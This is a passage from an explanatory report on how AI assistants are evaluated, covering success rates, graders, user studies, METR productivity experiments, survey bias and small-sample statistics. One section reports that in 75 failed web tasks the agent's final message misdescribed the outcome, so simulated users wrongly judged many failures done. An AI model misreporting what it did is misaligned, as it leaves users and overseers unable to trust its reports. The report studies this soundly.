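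Larger errors come from the rule itself. One simulated user in PersonaCUABench wanted to hire a freelancer and asked the agent to confirm a fixed price before sending anything. The agent prepared the offer and stopped. The user rated this 5 out of 5, but the automatic check recorded a failure because the original task was to send the offer. In 343 action attempts, an agent failed a reworded task that it had passed with the original wording. Of these failures, 138 (40%) were stops that the user had asked for.

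An expert can recognise a good result that nobody anticipated, but experts cost more and do not always agree. Bean's team had three doctors revise each scenario until they all agreed on what the patient should do. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms, and the team accepted any condition that at least one of them had named. This gives a clear answer key but also removes the cases that doctors would argue about, which may be the ones where patients most need help. In the hiring study, the two graders divided the items between them, so readers can't tell how often they would have given the same notebook different scores.

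Users know best what they wanted, but they may be unable to tell whether the assistant provided it. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five doctors and ten laypeople rated chatbots' answers to patients' questions. The doctors' ratings differed clearly between chatbots on accuracy and potential harm, while the laypeople rated all the chatbots favourably, with little difference between them.

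Knowing the subject helps less when an error takes effort to find. The 20 professionals also reviewed a flawed analysis without using AI. Seventy per cent noticed that it left out people who didn't use the software under study, an omission the text stated. Nobody noticed that the text explained what a negative correlation would mean when the figures showed correlations close to zero. Finding that error required comparing the text with the figures.

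The fourth possible judge is another language model, which can grade thousands of results overnight. In the hiring study, a model proposed 160 scores and the experts then checked them. They changed 15, so by their standard the model was right about 91% of the time. But most of the corrections were on the item about circular labels, the error that the task was designed to reveal. That item had only 20 scores, one per notebook, so the model got at least 8 of them wrong.

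The model that judged the information tasks in PersonaCUABench agreed with two human annotators on 86% and 88% of decisions about whether an agent had met a requirement. An overall figure like this could hide the same kind of weakness. If testers can check only some of a model's grades, they should start with the items where a mistake would matter most, and preferably score them before seeing the model's grades, which might influence their own.

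### Failed tasks that looked finished

Judges differ most when an agent acts where the user can't see. After each attempt, Li and colleagues asked the simulated user whether the agent had done what it was asked. At that point the user had seen only the conversation, the agent's final message and a list of open browser tabs. For action tasks, they asked again after showing the user what had changed on the website.

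The simulated users judged 56% of 800 failed attempts at reworded action tasks to be done when the agent finished, and 27% after they checked the website. An evaluation based only on their first judgments would have counted more than half of the failures as successes.

A single model, GPT-5.6-terra, played every user and gave all of these ratings. Two human annotators also rated satisfaction for 990 attempts on 22 of the tasks. On delivery, each gave the same score out of 5 as the simulated user about 37% of the time and came within one point almost 80% of the time. The reported comparison covers only satisfaction scores, not judgements of whether a task was done, so the 56% may be quite different for real users.

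Part of the fall from 56% to 27% also seems to come from how the users were simulated. When the agent had stopped because the user wanted a draft, the simulated users judged 62% of tasks done on delivery but only 7% after checking, although they had found no mistake. The model playing the user still had the original instruction to send the message or place the order, and it seems to have applied that instruction once the check showed that nothing had changed. A real person who had asked for a draft would probably expect it to be unsent.

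The comparison is cleaner for the other 205 failures among the attempts that had done worse after rewording. Simulated users judged 46% of them done when the agent delivered its work and 27% after checking. The agent's final message misdescribed the outcome in 75 of these failures. On delivery, users judged 55% of those done, compared with 41% of the failures where the message was accurate. Inaccurate messages may explain some of the mistaken verdicts, but users also accepted many failures that the agent had described correctly.

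Even when an agent fully completed a reworded task, the simulated user gave it the top rating only 63% of the time, compared with 84% for tasks in the original wording. A person who asked for a short answer, or one that works on a phone, may get every fact on the checklist but not in the form they wanted.

### The person, the assistant and the two together

Testers need up to three task success rates, for the person alone, the assistant alone and both together. Suppose people complete 60% of their tasks with an assistant. This is a good result if they would have completed 30% without it and a bad one if they would have completed 70%. If the assistant would have completed 90% without them, perhaps they should let it do the tasks by itself.

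Bean's medical trial measured all three, with the control group standing in for the person alone. It also included a fourth condition, in which a language model played the patient:

| Who did the task | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the whole scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People using the models | below 34.5% | below 44.2% |
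| People using their usual sources | 1.76 times the odds of people using the models | no significant difference from people using the models |

The last two rows are the relevant comparison for someone deciding whether to offer these models to the public, and they give no reason to offer them. The first row helps explain what went wrong, but it doesn't describe an option that patients have, because the models in that row received a complete written account of the case, which a patient at home would have to write. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the difference between a patient's vague first message and such a prepared case the "preformulation gap", and criticizes tests on prepared cases for never measuring whether a model can close it.

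In the transcripts of conversations with people, the models mentioned a relevant condition 66% to 73% of the time, down from about 95% when they had the full scenario. Of 30 sampled conversations, 16 began with only part of the necessary information, and in 7 of those the person added more symptoms later. The drop between the models' suggestions and people's final answers was even larger.

The models' advice was hard to use, which helps explain why people ignored good suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, but only 34% of these were right, and people had little to help them tell which ones to keep. Of the conditions that people then listed, 39% were right.

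Simulated patients did much better than real ones at naming conditions, and their results did not predict which scenarios real people would find hard. This is another reason to be cautious about the simulated users in PersonaCUABench, although those had detailed personal profiles and did different tasks. Li and colleagues found that most points were lost after the user had stated the requirement, when the agent worked on it but got it wrong. Only 17% of the attempts that lost points lost them purely because the user had left something out. Real users may well leave out more. Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which simulated users gave more complete information at the start than people did.

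Bean and colleagues collected the trial's data from August to October 2024, using GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. They expected newer models to do better on medical tests, but were unsure whether people using those models would also do better. Nobody appears to have repeated the trial with members of the public and newer models. Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) tested five newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 17 medical scenarios, but they did so without human users and were responding to a different study. They object that the model in that study had to choose among four letters and could not ask questions, which is not how people use a chatbot.

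Other trials show that the result depends on who uses the model and for what. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 medical students diagnosed written cases. Those with a language model ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, versus 32.4% for those without one. On a case of a rare blood vessel disease, 85% of the students with the model were right and none of the others were. Medical students probably know better than laypeople which details to give a model and which of its suggestions make sense.

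But training doesn't guarantee a benefit. In *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students*, teams of students made decisions in simulated emergencies, and access to a model made them neither faster nor more accurate. In 3 of the 18 scenarios, every team with the model chose the wrong answer. The teams also talked less among themselves while they consulted it.

The choice of comparison can reverse the conclusion drawn from the same data. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* summarises a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and both together. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. A seller could truthfully cite the first result to show that AI improves people's work, and a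 critic could cite the second to show that combining the two makes the work worse than it needs to be. The first comparison is relevant if a person will do the task anyway, and the second if the organisation can choose who does it.

### What a success rate leaves out

Users may be unable to explain the result of a finished task. In the hiring study, the seven participants who understood their work best had notebooks that were 30% complete on average, compared with 76% for the eleven who understood it least. One expert data scientist answered all the researchers' questions correctly but completed only an eighth of the task. Participants thought understanding mattered because they might have to defend the work to managers or fix it later. For a one-off task, such as converting a file, users may not need to understand the work, so a success rate that doesn't measure understanding is nearly as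 useful.

Success rates also count all failures equally. In Bean's trial, two people sent models very similar messages describing the symptoms of a bleed around the brain. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. A plain success rate counts that second answer the same as sending someone with a cold to a doctor. The trial therefore also reported how often people underestimated and overestimated how urgent a case was.

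Rare errors may not appear in a test. If an assistant gives dangerous advice once in 1,000 answers, a test of 100 answers has about a 90% chance of containing none. Yet if that assistant gives a million answers a day, about 1,000 of them would contain dangerous advice. Testers who worry about a particular kind of harm have to write tasks designed to provoke it, and report the results separately from the success rate for ordinary tasks.

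Another problem is that someone other than the user usually chooses the tasks in a test. Bean's participants were not ill, and the professionals in the hiring study would not normally have had to predict who would resign. Outside a test, people learn what an assistant is good at and stop asking it to do other things. This raises its success rate in everyday use, but the rate excludes the tasks people have given up on.

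An assistant's success rate can fall when the assistant improves, because users start giving it harder tasks. Suppose an old version succeeds at 90% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, and users give it 90 easy tasks and 10 hard ones. Its success rate is 83%. A new version succeeds at 95% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, so users begin to give it 50 of each. Its success rate is 72.5%, although it is better at both kinds of task and completes 25 hard ones instead of 2. To compare the versions fairly, a company needs to run both on the same tasks. To find out whether the new one is more useful, it also needs to know which tasks people now bring to it.

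### Counting interactions

Judging results takes work, so companies and researchers often measure how much people use an assistant instead. Zubatiy, Mathur and colleagues (2027), in *Measuring "Success" In the Transition from Pre- to Post-LLM Conversational Agents*, describe how this misled them. They placed Google Home speakers in the homes of 26 pairs of people, each an older adult with mild cognitive impairment and a care partner, for ten weeks at a time. They recorded 9,328 interactions and at first took more interactions as a sign of more success.

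Some of the people who used the speakers most were unhappy with them. They kept repeating commands that the speaker failed to carry out, and the log counted each attempt as another interaction. In a smaller study with seven pairs, the speaker reminded people to take their medication. About 38% of the interactions came from misunderstandings, such as people asking the speaker if it was sure they hadn't already taken a pill and then trying to explain their routine to it.

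Those speakers came before today's language models and understood only fixed kinds of command. Newer assistants misunderstand less, but their successes can go unrecorded. Zubatiy's team is now testing an assistant called Robin, which starts a conversation twice a day at times the user has chosen. A woman who hears her reminder, takes her pill and says nothing produces no recorded interaction, and neither does a woman who was in the garden and missed it. While the researchers were setting up Robin, one participant asked whether they had to do anything or whether it would just work. If Robin works without the user having to do anything, the number of recorded interactions will be low.

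If people are free to choose and stop using an assistant altogether, something is probably wrong, and usage counts will show it sooner than a yearly survey. But the number of interactions can rise because an assistant is helpful or entertaining, or because it keeps failing.

Zubatiy and colleagues conclude that researchers should give more weight to what participants tell them than to numbers. This makes sense for companionship or relief from worry, which only participants can report. To check whether a medication reminder worked, researchers can also count the pills left in the box.

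## Why people misreport their own experience and performance

If researchers ask an older woman whether a smart speaker's reminders helped her take her pills, she may say yes because she likes the researchers, or because she expected the speaker to help. She may also have lost track of how many pills she took, and she can only guess how many she would have forgotten without the speaker. These errors have different causes, so a remedy for one may not fix the others. Reversing some of the items can offset acquiescence, the tendency to agree with any statement, but it won't cancel these errors.

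### Courtesy towards the researcher

*Demand characteristics* are cues in a study that suggest what the researcher hopes to find. Participants who notice them often adjust their answers, usually because they want to be helpful.

Dell, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2012), in *"Yours is Better!" Participant Response Bias in HCI*, measured how much response bias affects people's judgments of technology. They interviewed 450 men in Bangalore, India, for two or three minutes each. Some were students at an elite scientific institute and the others drove auto rickshaws (three-wheeled taxis).

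In the first experiment, the interviewer showed 200 men the same music video on two identical phones. She said one phone used her new video player, and asked which video looked better or whether they looked the same. The video on the phone she had linked to her player was preferred by 103 men, while 41 preferred the other and 56 saw no difference. The preference was strongest when a foreign interviewer spoke to drivers through a translator (35 to 7) and weakest when a local interviewer spoke to students (24 to 14).

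In the second experiment, one video really was worse. Dell and colleagues cut its resolution from 640 × 480 pixels to 120 × 90 and halved its frame rate. Each row of the table covers 50 men:

| Participants | Who claimed the worse video as hers | Preferred the worse video | Preferred the better video | Saw no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drivers | nobody | 4 | 38 | 8 |
| Drivers | local interviewer | 18 | 29 | 3 |
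| Drivers | foreign interviewer with translator | 27 | 19 | 4 |
| Students | nobody | 1 | 47 | 2 |
| Students | foreign interviewer | 10 | 38 | 2 |

The rows marked "nobody" show the results of the obvious remedy, which is to leave out the interviewer's sentence about her new player. Almost no one then preferred the worse video. The difference between the two interviewers is less certain, because it was not statistically significant in the first experiment and only just significant in the second. The foreign interviewer also always had a translator beside her when she spoke to drivers, so they may have been responding to her status or to the presence of a second person.

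Some of this favourable reporting may also be sincere rather than polite. Students who had watched two identical videos praised the interviewer's for its frame rate or its smoother colours, and Dell and colleagues conclude that they believed what they said. That is plausible, though polite people who have to give a reason can usually find one even if they don't believe it. An anonymous questionnaire may help when people are hiding their opinion, but not when their opinion has changed. Not telling participants who made the product should help in both cases.

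The men in Bangalore had a few seconds to judge something they had no stake in. People who have worked with an assistant for weeks have much more experience to base their answers on, so courtesy probably affects them less. But researchers often evaluate assistants they built themselves, as with CoSLR and KICoPro. They can reduce the effect of courtesy by asking outsiders to run the sessions, or by having people compare their assistant with a competitor's without telling them which is which.

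### Expectations

Even if participants don't know who made an assistant, they may have heard claims about how good it is. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, tested how such claims affect people's ratings. They randomly assigned 162 people in the United States to one of six language models, three from OpenAI's GPT family and three from Anthropic's Claude family. Each person first read a page giving a model's name and scores for its abilities. A third of them read about a stronger model than the one they were about to use, another third read about a weaker one, and the rest read an accurate description.

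Everyone then did three tasks with the model. They tried to reproduce a target picture, wrote a message about a sales job and invented funny acronyms. They rated the model before and after:

| Description | Perceived intelligence before use (1–7) | Usefulness and ease before use (1–5) | Change in ratings after use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too flattering | 5.46 | 4.21 | fell |
| Accurate | 5.33 | 4.05 | fell slightly |
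| Too modest | 4.79 | 3.96 | rose |

Before use, people who had read the flattering description rated the model's intelligence 0.66 standard deviations higher than people who had read the modest one, and its usefulness and ease of use 0.43 higher. At that point, the description was all they had to go on. After three tasks, the gap had narrowed but not closed.

The paper's title claims more than this result can support. Morabito and colleagues tested whether the gap before use was statistically significant, but their main text gives neither a test nor a size for the gap that remained afterward. They have better evidence about the quality of people's work. People who used stronger models produced better work, whatever description they had read, and the description had no significant effect on quality. The quality of people's work also did not predict how their ratings changed. Ratings rose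 when people felt the model had exceeded their expectations and fell when they felt it had disappointed them.

The study may have found no link between quality and ratings partly because its quality grades were noisy. GPT-5 graded the work, and its grades had a correlation of only 0.30 with those of human raters, who agreed with each other no better. Grades this noisy could hide a moderate link. Agreement with "the model met my expectations" predicted better ratings, which is unsurprising because both are opinions about the same model from the same session.

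The descriptions affected behaviour as well as ratings. On the acronym task, people who expected a strong model sent more and shorter messages and submitted answers closer to the model's wording, while people who expected a weak model did more of the inventing themselves. Telling participants that they are about to try "our most advanced assistant" may therefore change how they use it.

Morabito and colleagues recommend either hiding the model's identity or measuring people's expectations beforehand and adjusting for them. They tested neither remedy, and they note that users may recognise a model by its writing style. A company comparing two versions of its own assistant can easily hide which is which by giving both the same name and description and assigning users at random. This would not stop an assistant from earning better ratings through flattery, which works during the conversation.

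### Judging one's own results

Researchers can check people's beliefs about their own scores, but not their opinions about usefulness, against a correct answer. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had people use AI to solve 20 logic problems from the admission test for American law schools, then estimate how many they had got right. A second study added a group without AI and offered everyone a 50 pence bonus for an estimate close to their true score.

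| Group | People | Problems solved | Problems they thought they had solved | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, with ChatGPT | 246 | 13.0 | 16.5 | 3.5 |
| Study 2, with ChatGPT and a bonus | 245 | 13.3 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Study 2, without AI but with a bonus | 207 | 9.7 | 13.6 | 3.9 |

The bonus did not stop people from overestimating their scores. It was small, and the second study had no group without it, so we can only judge its effect by comparing the two studies. But if people overestimated their scores simply because they hadn't bothered to think about them, we would expect the bonus to have helped somewhat.

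In the second study, people without AI overestimated their scores by just as much as people who used ChatGPT. ChatGPT raised both people's scores and their estimates of those scores by about three and a half points, so the average error stayed the same. Fernandes and colleagues found a stronger bias with AI in their first study, but the comparison group in that study came from earlier research by another team.

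*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) gives a reason why AI might make self-assessment harder. A beginner's inexperience used to show in her essays, which gave her some idea of her own ability. With an assistant, she can produce an expert-looking essay without becoming an expert, so she can learn less about her own ability from the quality of the text.

For logic problems with multiple-choice answers, a simpler explanation may be enough: participants overestimated their own scores because they overestimated ChatGPT's. After the first study, they thought ChatGPT would have solved 17.7 of the 20 problems by itself, but it averaged 13.65 in 100 test runs. More than half described relying on it heavily, often by pasting in the question and accepting the answer. Someone who copies from a source she believes is right 18 times out of 20 will naturally believe her own score is about 18.

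People who rated their technical understanding of AI more highly tended to overestimate their scores slightly more (a correlation of 0.21). People's confidence in individual answers was also a poor guide to whether they were right. On a scale from 0 to 100, confidence averaged 82 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones.

To measure performance reliably, testers have to mark the work. They can't just subtract a few points from everyone's estimate of their own score, because the direction of the error varies. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), 704 people predicted their scores on a six-question final test, and all five groups underestimated themselves, by 0.5 to 0.9 questions on average. Some groups had received feedback intended to make them reflect on their own thinking, rewards for effort, or both, but the accuracy of the predictions did not differ significantly between the groups.

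### Guessing what would have happened without AI

Users and managers often want to know how much of a score they owe to the assistant, which marking the work doesn't show. To judge this, a person has to compare their result with how they would have done without the assistant. Participants in the first study by Fernandes and colleagues thought they would have solved 11.6 problems without ChatGPT, so they believed it had added 4.9. People who did the same problems without AI in the earlier research averaged 9.5, which makes the real gain about 3.5. The participants had overestimated their scores both with and without ChatGPT, so the two errors partly cancelled out in their estimate of the gain.

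Time is harder to judge than a test score, and errors in judging it can reverse the result. The best-known example is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a study by METR, a research organisation that studies the abilities of AI systems. METR recruited 16 software developers who had worked on their projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and a simulated coin flip decided for nearly every task whether they could use AI. When they could, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

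Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut their task time by 24%. Afterwards, they estimated a 20% cut. Tasks actually took 19% longer when AI was allowed (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%).

Suppose a task would have taken a developer 100 minutes by hand but took her 119 minutes with AI. If she believes AI saved her 20% of the time, she must think the task would have taken about 149 minutes by hand. She may know how long she spent with AI but overestimate how long the task would have taken without it, because she never did it that way.

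The evidence suggests that the developers misjudged AI's effect on their speed because they never did the same task both with and without it, so they had no direct comparison. On tasks with screen recordings, the slowdown was 24% based on the times they reported and 25% based on the recordings, so they reported their working time accurately. They were also fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longer than others.

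Some of the developers may have mistaken ease for speed. One reported that working with AI felt like less effort, and 69% kept using Cursor after the study, though another developer noticed no difference in effort. Becker and colleagues treat this explanation as uncertain. It is also incomplete, because economists and machine-learning experts who had only read about the study predicted even larger time savings (39% and 38%), and they can't have been misled by how the work felt.

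The results apply to experts using early-2025 tools on large, old projects they knew very well. Becker and colleagues warn against concluding that AI slows down developers in general. The finding about self-report is more likely to hold for later tools, because people using better tools still don't experience doing the same work by hand.

### When people won't work without AI

Random assignment provides the missing comparison as long as people are willing to do some of their work without AI. In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. By February 2026, Becker, Rush and colleagues had concluded that its results were unreliable (*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, 2026).

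Many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI, and some declined to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made it easier to refuse. Between 30% and 50% of the developers who took part said they were holding back some tasks. One avoided submitting tasks they expected to take two hours with AI and twenty without it. Another finished none of the tasks for which the researchers had prohibited AI.

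In a simplified example, a developer has 100 tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. With AI, 60 of them would take nine hours each and 40 would take two, a total saving of 38%. If the developer keeps 30 of those 40 tasks out of the experiment, the measured saving falls to 20%, even if the coin flips are fair and the timing is accurate.

Developers increasingly did something else while an AI agent worked, so they found it hard to say how long each task had taken. Reported times had matched the screen recordings in the first study, but they were no longer reliable for these developers.

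METR (2026) still published the raw estimates. Returning developers took 18% less time on tasks with AI (an interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit, and that AI was likely speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year before, but it considers its data very weak evidence of the size of this increase.

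### Three times faster, or twice as valuable

Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics, PhD students, founders and managers, about their gains from AI. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. On three differently worded questions about the *value* of their work, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

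Gains in speed and value differ because AI changes which tasks people take on. A researcher may now build an interactive chart of her data in half an hour instead of two days, but before AI she wouldn't have built it at all, and her project hardly needs it. If she thinks of such tasks when answering a questionnaire about how much faster she works, her answer will overstate her employer's gain.

Even the lower figures may be unreliable. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could inspect published work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Two of the value questions should have produced nearly equivalent answers but did not. Respondents also put their gain in March 2025 at 1.3 times, around when developers in the first experiment were working more slowly with AI. This difference is a reason for caution, though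 not a contradiction, because the two groups did different work and the questions were about different things.

METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. They knew about the 2025 experiment, and METR leans weakly towards thinking this made their estimates more accurate. It may instead have made them too pessimistic, or their work may offer fewer chances to benefit from AI. If knowing about the experiment did make them more accurate, telling people about the error before they answer could be a simple remedy. A researcher could test this by warning a random half of the respondents in a study that also measures their output.

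Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, and many other respondents came from its staff's professional networks, so the survey did not have a random sample of technical workers.

For early 2026, the evidence supports a real speedup of uncertain size. The 19% slowdown doesn't rule out the threefold speed gain, because the tools improved greatly in the year between the two studies and the developers with the most to gain were the most likely to avoid the second experiment. But the threefold gain is still people's own guess, and the problems with the second experiment don't make that guess more accurate.

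### Measuring the effect in other ways

Researchers have since tried to measure AI's effects without asking people to guess how they would have worked without it or requiring a group to stop using it. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) analysed records of 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, from 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. It compared changes in work after a firm adopted the tools with changes at other firms over the same period. The tools made coding more productive, but the firms' software output did not rise in proportion. With AI agents, code reviews took longer and more changes needed revision.

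A programmer might truthfully report that an agent saved her an hour without knowing that a colleague spent part of an hour checking her code. Work logs can reveal the colleague's time. But firms choose when to adopt AI, and early adopters may already have been changing in other ways, so changes in their logs may not be due to AI. Counts of activity can also mislead. Becker and colleagues point out that AI may produce longer code that does the same thing, or lead people to split one change into several.

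According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR researchers spent 11 weeks studying the AI company Anthropic. They examined test results for its models, figures on computing power and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of the acceleration. The estimated pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one, depending on how they analysed the tests.

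Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative, to protect information that could help competitors.

The newest approach avoids the refusals by letting everyone use AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot study from November, randomly assigned people either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of active work to make a program for training models run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

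Everyone has the same task, so nobody can hold back the tasks on which AI helps most, and the program's running time is easy to measure. But the result shows only the gain from one model to the next on a single task. A company can't use it to work out how much faster its staff work than they would without AI.

### Why a larger survey doesn't remove bias

These studies are small or cover one profession. *AI and Time at Work* (Lazer, Uslu and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Northeastern University survey of 38,375 American adults, but it relies on people's own estimates of the time AI saved them. Of the 20,275 who worked, 33% used AI for work at least monthly and said it saved them an hour a week or more.

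If these workers were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 0.6 percentage points either side of 33%. With 200 workers, it would extend 6.5 points. Some people guess too high and others too low, so random errors mostly cancel out in a large sample.

Bias doesn't cancel out, because it moves many answers the same way. Suppose a fifth of the people who reported saving an hour were wrong about it and nobody made the opposite mistake. The true share would then be 26.4%, and the survey would be 6.6 points too high whatever its size. If p is the share of people who report a saving, n the number of workers and b the bias, the typical total error is

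√(p(1 − p)/n + b²)

| Workers surveyed | Typical random error | Bias | Typical total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 3.3 points | 6.6 points | 7.4 points |
| 2,000 | 1.1 points | 6.6 points | 6.7 points |
| 20,275 | 0.3 points | 6.6 points | 6.6 points |

In this example, surveying a hundred times as many people reduces the total error by about a tenth. The interval from 20,275 workers is also more misleading, because it would almost certainly exclude the true share of 26.4%, while the interval from 200 would include it about half the time.

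The 6.6-point bias is invented, and nobody knows the real one. To say how many hours AI saves them, people have to guess how long their work would have taken without it, and the developers got that guess wrong. The Japanese government's estimate that Gennai saved its weekly users 1.83 hours has the same weakness. But we can't assume that nurses, accountants and salespeople in 2026 misjudge by as much as 16 programmers did in early 2025.

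Lazer and colleagues may have introduced a second bias by recruiting respondents online without random sampling. They weighted the answers to match the population by race and ethnicity, age, gender, education and type of area, but the weights can't correct for other differences. If people who answer online surveys are keener on new technology than other people of the same age and education, the survey will overstate how many workers use AI.

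The large sample is still useful for comparing groups. Among workers who used AI, 83% of those with formal training from their employer reported saving at least an hour a week, compared with 67% of those without. If both groups exaggerate equally, the difference between them is mostly unaffected. But people whose employer has paid for training may feel they ought to be saving time, and so exaggerate more.

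### What people can still tell researchers

Self-reports are the best available source on some questions. Developers who worked more slowly with AI may have been right to keep using it if the work was more pleasant or less tiring. Task times don't measure that, and an employer who looked only at them might take away a tool that was keeping people from quitting.

People can also report many facts accurately when the event is recent and the question doesn't require them to imagine what would have happened otherwise. In METR's first study, asking developers how long they spent on a task worked well, at least while they did one thing at a time, but asking how much time AI saved them did not. Dell and colleagues likewise recommend asking participants for facts instead of opinions where possible. A tester can ask users which answers they checked, what they had to correct and whether they finished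 the task by hand, and then compare some of the replies with the logs.

Self-report can even reveal that a measurement has gone wrong. In its second experiment, METR asked developers and learned that they were holding back the tasks on which AI helped most. The recorded times would not have shown this, because those tasks never entered the data.

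## What can be learned from a small group of users

One developer's remark would have been enough to alert METR to the held-back tasks, but METR needed more than one developer to measure how much AI speeds up developers in general. People who test AI assistants also want to find faults and measure how well the assistant works. A group large enough to find faults is usually too small to measure a success rate or compare two assistants.

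Most user studies involve small groups. In *Local Standards for Sample Size at CHI*, Caine reviewed every paper from the 2014 meeting of CHI, a leading conference on how people use computers, and found that the most common number of participants was 12.

### Finding faults

Suppose a fault affects a share p of an assistant's users. A tester who watches one user has a chance of 1 − p of not seeing it. If the users work independently, the chance of not seeing it with any of n users is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of seeing it at least once is

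1 − (1 − p)^n

Nielsen and Landauer (1993), in *A Mathematical Model of the Finding of Usability Problems*, fitted this formula to evaluations of eleven computer systems, including a calendar and a word processor. On average, one person revealed about 31% of the faults. With five people, the formula gives 1 − 0.69^5, or 84%. The figure became famous through Nielsen (2000), in *Why You Only Need to Test with 5 Users*, who rounded it to 85%. It falls quickly for rarer faults:

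| Share of users the fault affects | Chance of seeing it with 5 users | With 15 users | With 50 users |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | 84% | over 99% | almost 100% |
| 10% | 41% | 79% | 99% |
| 5% | 23% | 54% | 92% |
| 1% | 5% | 14% | 39% |

A tester would have to watch about 185 people to have an 84% chance of seeing a problem that affects one user in a hundred. MeasuringU's *Will Five Users Really Find 85% Of All Usability Problems?* adds that a tester who changes the tasks or the kind of user has to start counting again. For example, five people who test an assistant's summaries don't count toward the number needed to test its translations.

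The 31% is also an average of figures that ranged from 12% to 58%. In six of the eleven evaluations, evaluators inspected the system instead of watching users. The 58% came from one of these inspections, by specialists in both usability and voice-response systems, the kind of system they were inspecting. The 12% came from a package of office programs, in which fifteen users revealed 145 faults, 76 of which each affected only one user. Five users would have revealed about 47% of the faults. An assistant that drafts letters, writes code and answers medical questions probably has more in common with the office package than with the calendar, because two users may never ask it for the same kind of thing.

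Averaging causes a further problem when some faults are common and others are rare. If half of an assistant's faults affect 60% of users and the other half affect 2%, the average is still 31%. But five users would reveal 99% of the common faults and 10% of the rare ones, which is 54% overall, not the 84% that the formula predicts from the average. Woolrych and Cockton (2001), in *Why and when five test users aren’t enough*, object to the formula partly because it ignores how much people differ in the faults they reveal.

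In *Beyond the five-user assumption*, Faulkner (2003) tested 60 users and drew random sets from them. Some sets of five found 99% of the known problems, while others found only 55%. Every set of ten found at least 80%, and every set of twenty at least 95%. A team that runs a single test with five people therefore can't know whether they found most of the problems.

Nielsen recommended testing five users in each of several rounds. He advised a company that could afford 15 users to run three rounds of five, fixing the problems found before starting the next round. This is good advice because a fix may fail or cause a new problem. When a product has distinct groups of users, such as children and parents, he recommended testing three or four people from each group. The page with this advice also links to a recommendation of 20 users for measuring usability.

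Even if no one encounters the fault in the second round, the repair may have failed. If a fault affects 10% of users and the repair did nothing, there is a 59% chance that none of the next five users will run into it. It is better to check a repair by repeating the request that caused the fault, several times if the assistant's answers vary.

### Estimating an average score

Lauer and colleagues' five experts gave KICoPro, the diagram-drawing assistant, an average of 67.2 for usability and 48.8 for trust. To see how far such an average might be from the average of all similar experts, we can compute a confidence interval:

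mean ± t × s / √n

Here s is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores are spread, and n is the number of people. For a 95% interval, the multiplier t is 1.96 for very large groups. It rises to 2.78 for five people because five scores also give a poor estimate of the spread.

| Score | Mean | s | Calculation | 95% interval | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usability | 67.2 | 7.1 | 2.78 × 7.1 / √5 = 8.8 | 58 to 76 | 68 |
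| Trust | 48.8 | 10.5 | 2.78 × 10.5 / √5 = 13.0 | 36 to 62 | 60 |

Each benchmark lies inside its interval, so the study doesn't show that similar experts would score KICoPro below either one. An analyst who used 1.96 as the multiplier would get an interval of 40 to 58 for trust and wrongly conclude that trust was below 60.

The formula also assumes that scores roughly follow a bell curve, which can't be checked with only five users' scores. *Empirical Decision Rules for Improving the Uncertainty Reporting* (2021) raises a similar doubt about average System Usability Scale scores from small groups of users.

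In a group this small, one person can decide the result. One tester gave KICoPro the lowest scores for usability, trust and quality. Without that person, average usability would be 69.9, which is above the benchmark. This tester worked with process diagrams four or five days a week but used chatbots less than one day a week, a combination nobody else in the group had. The low scores could come from one person's bad experience, or they could be typical of experienced modellers who rarely use chatbots. To find out, Lauer and colleagues would need to test more people with this background.

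More testers would narrow the intervals, but slowly, because the width shrinks with the square root of the number of testers. If the spread stayed the same, it would take about 24 experts to estimate usability to within 3 points, and about 300 to distinguish KICoPro's score of 67.2 from the average of 68. That difference is too small to justify recruiting 300 experts.

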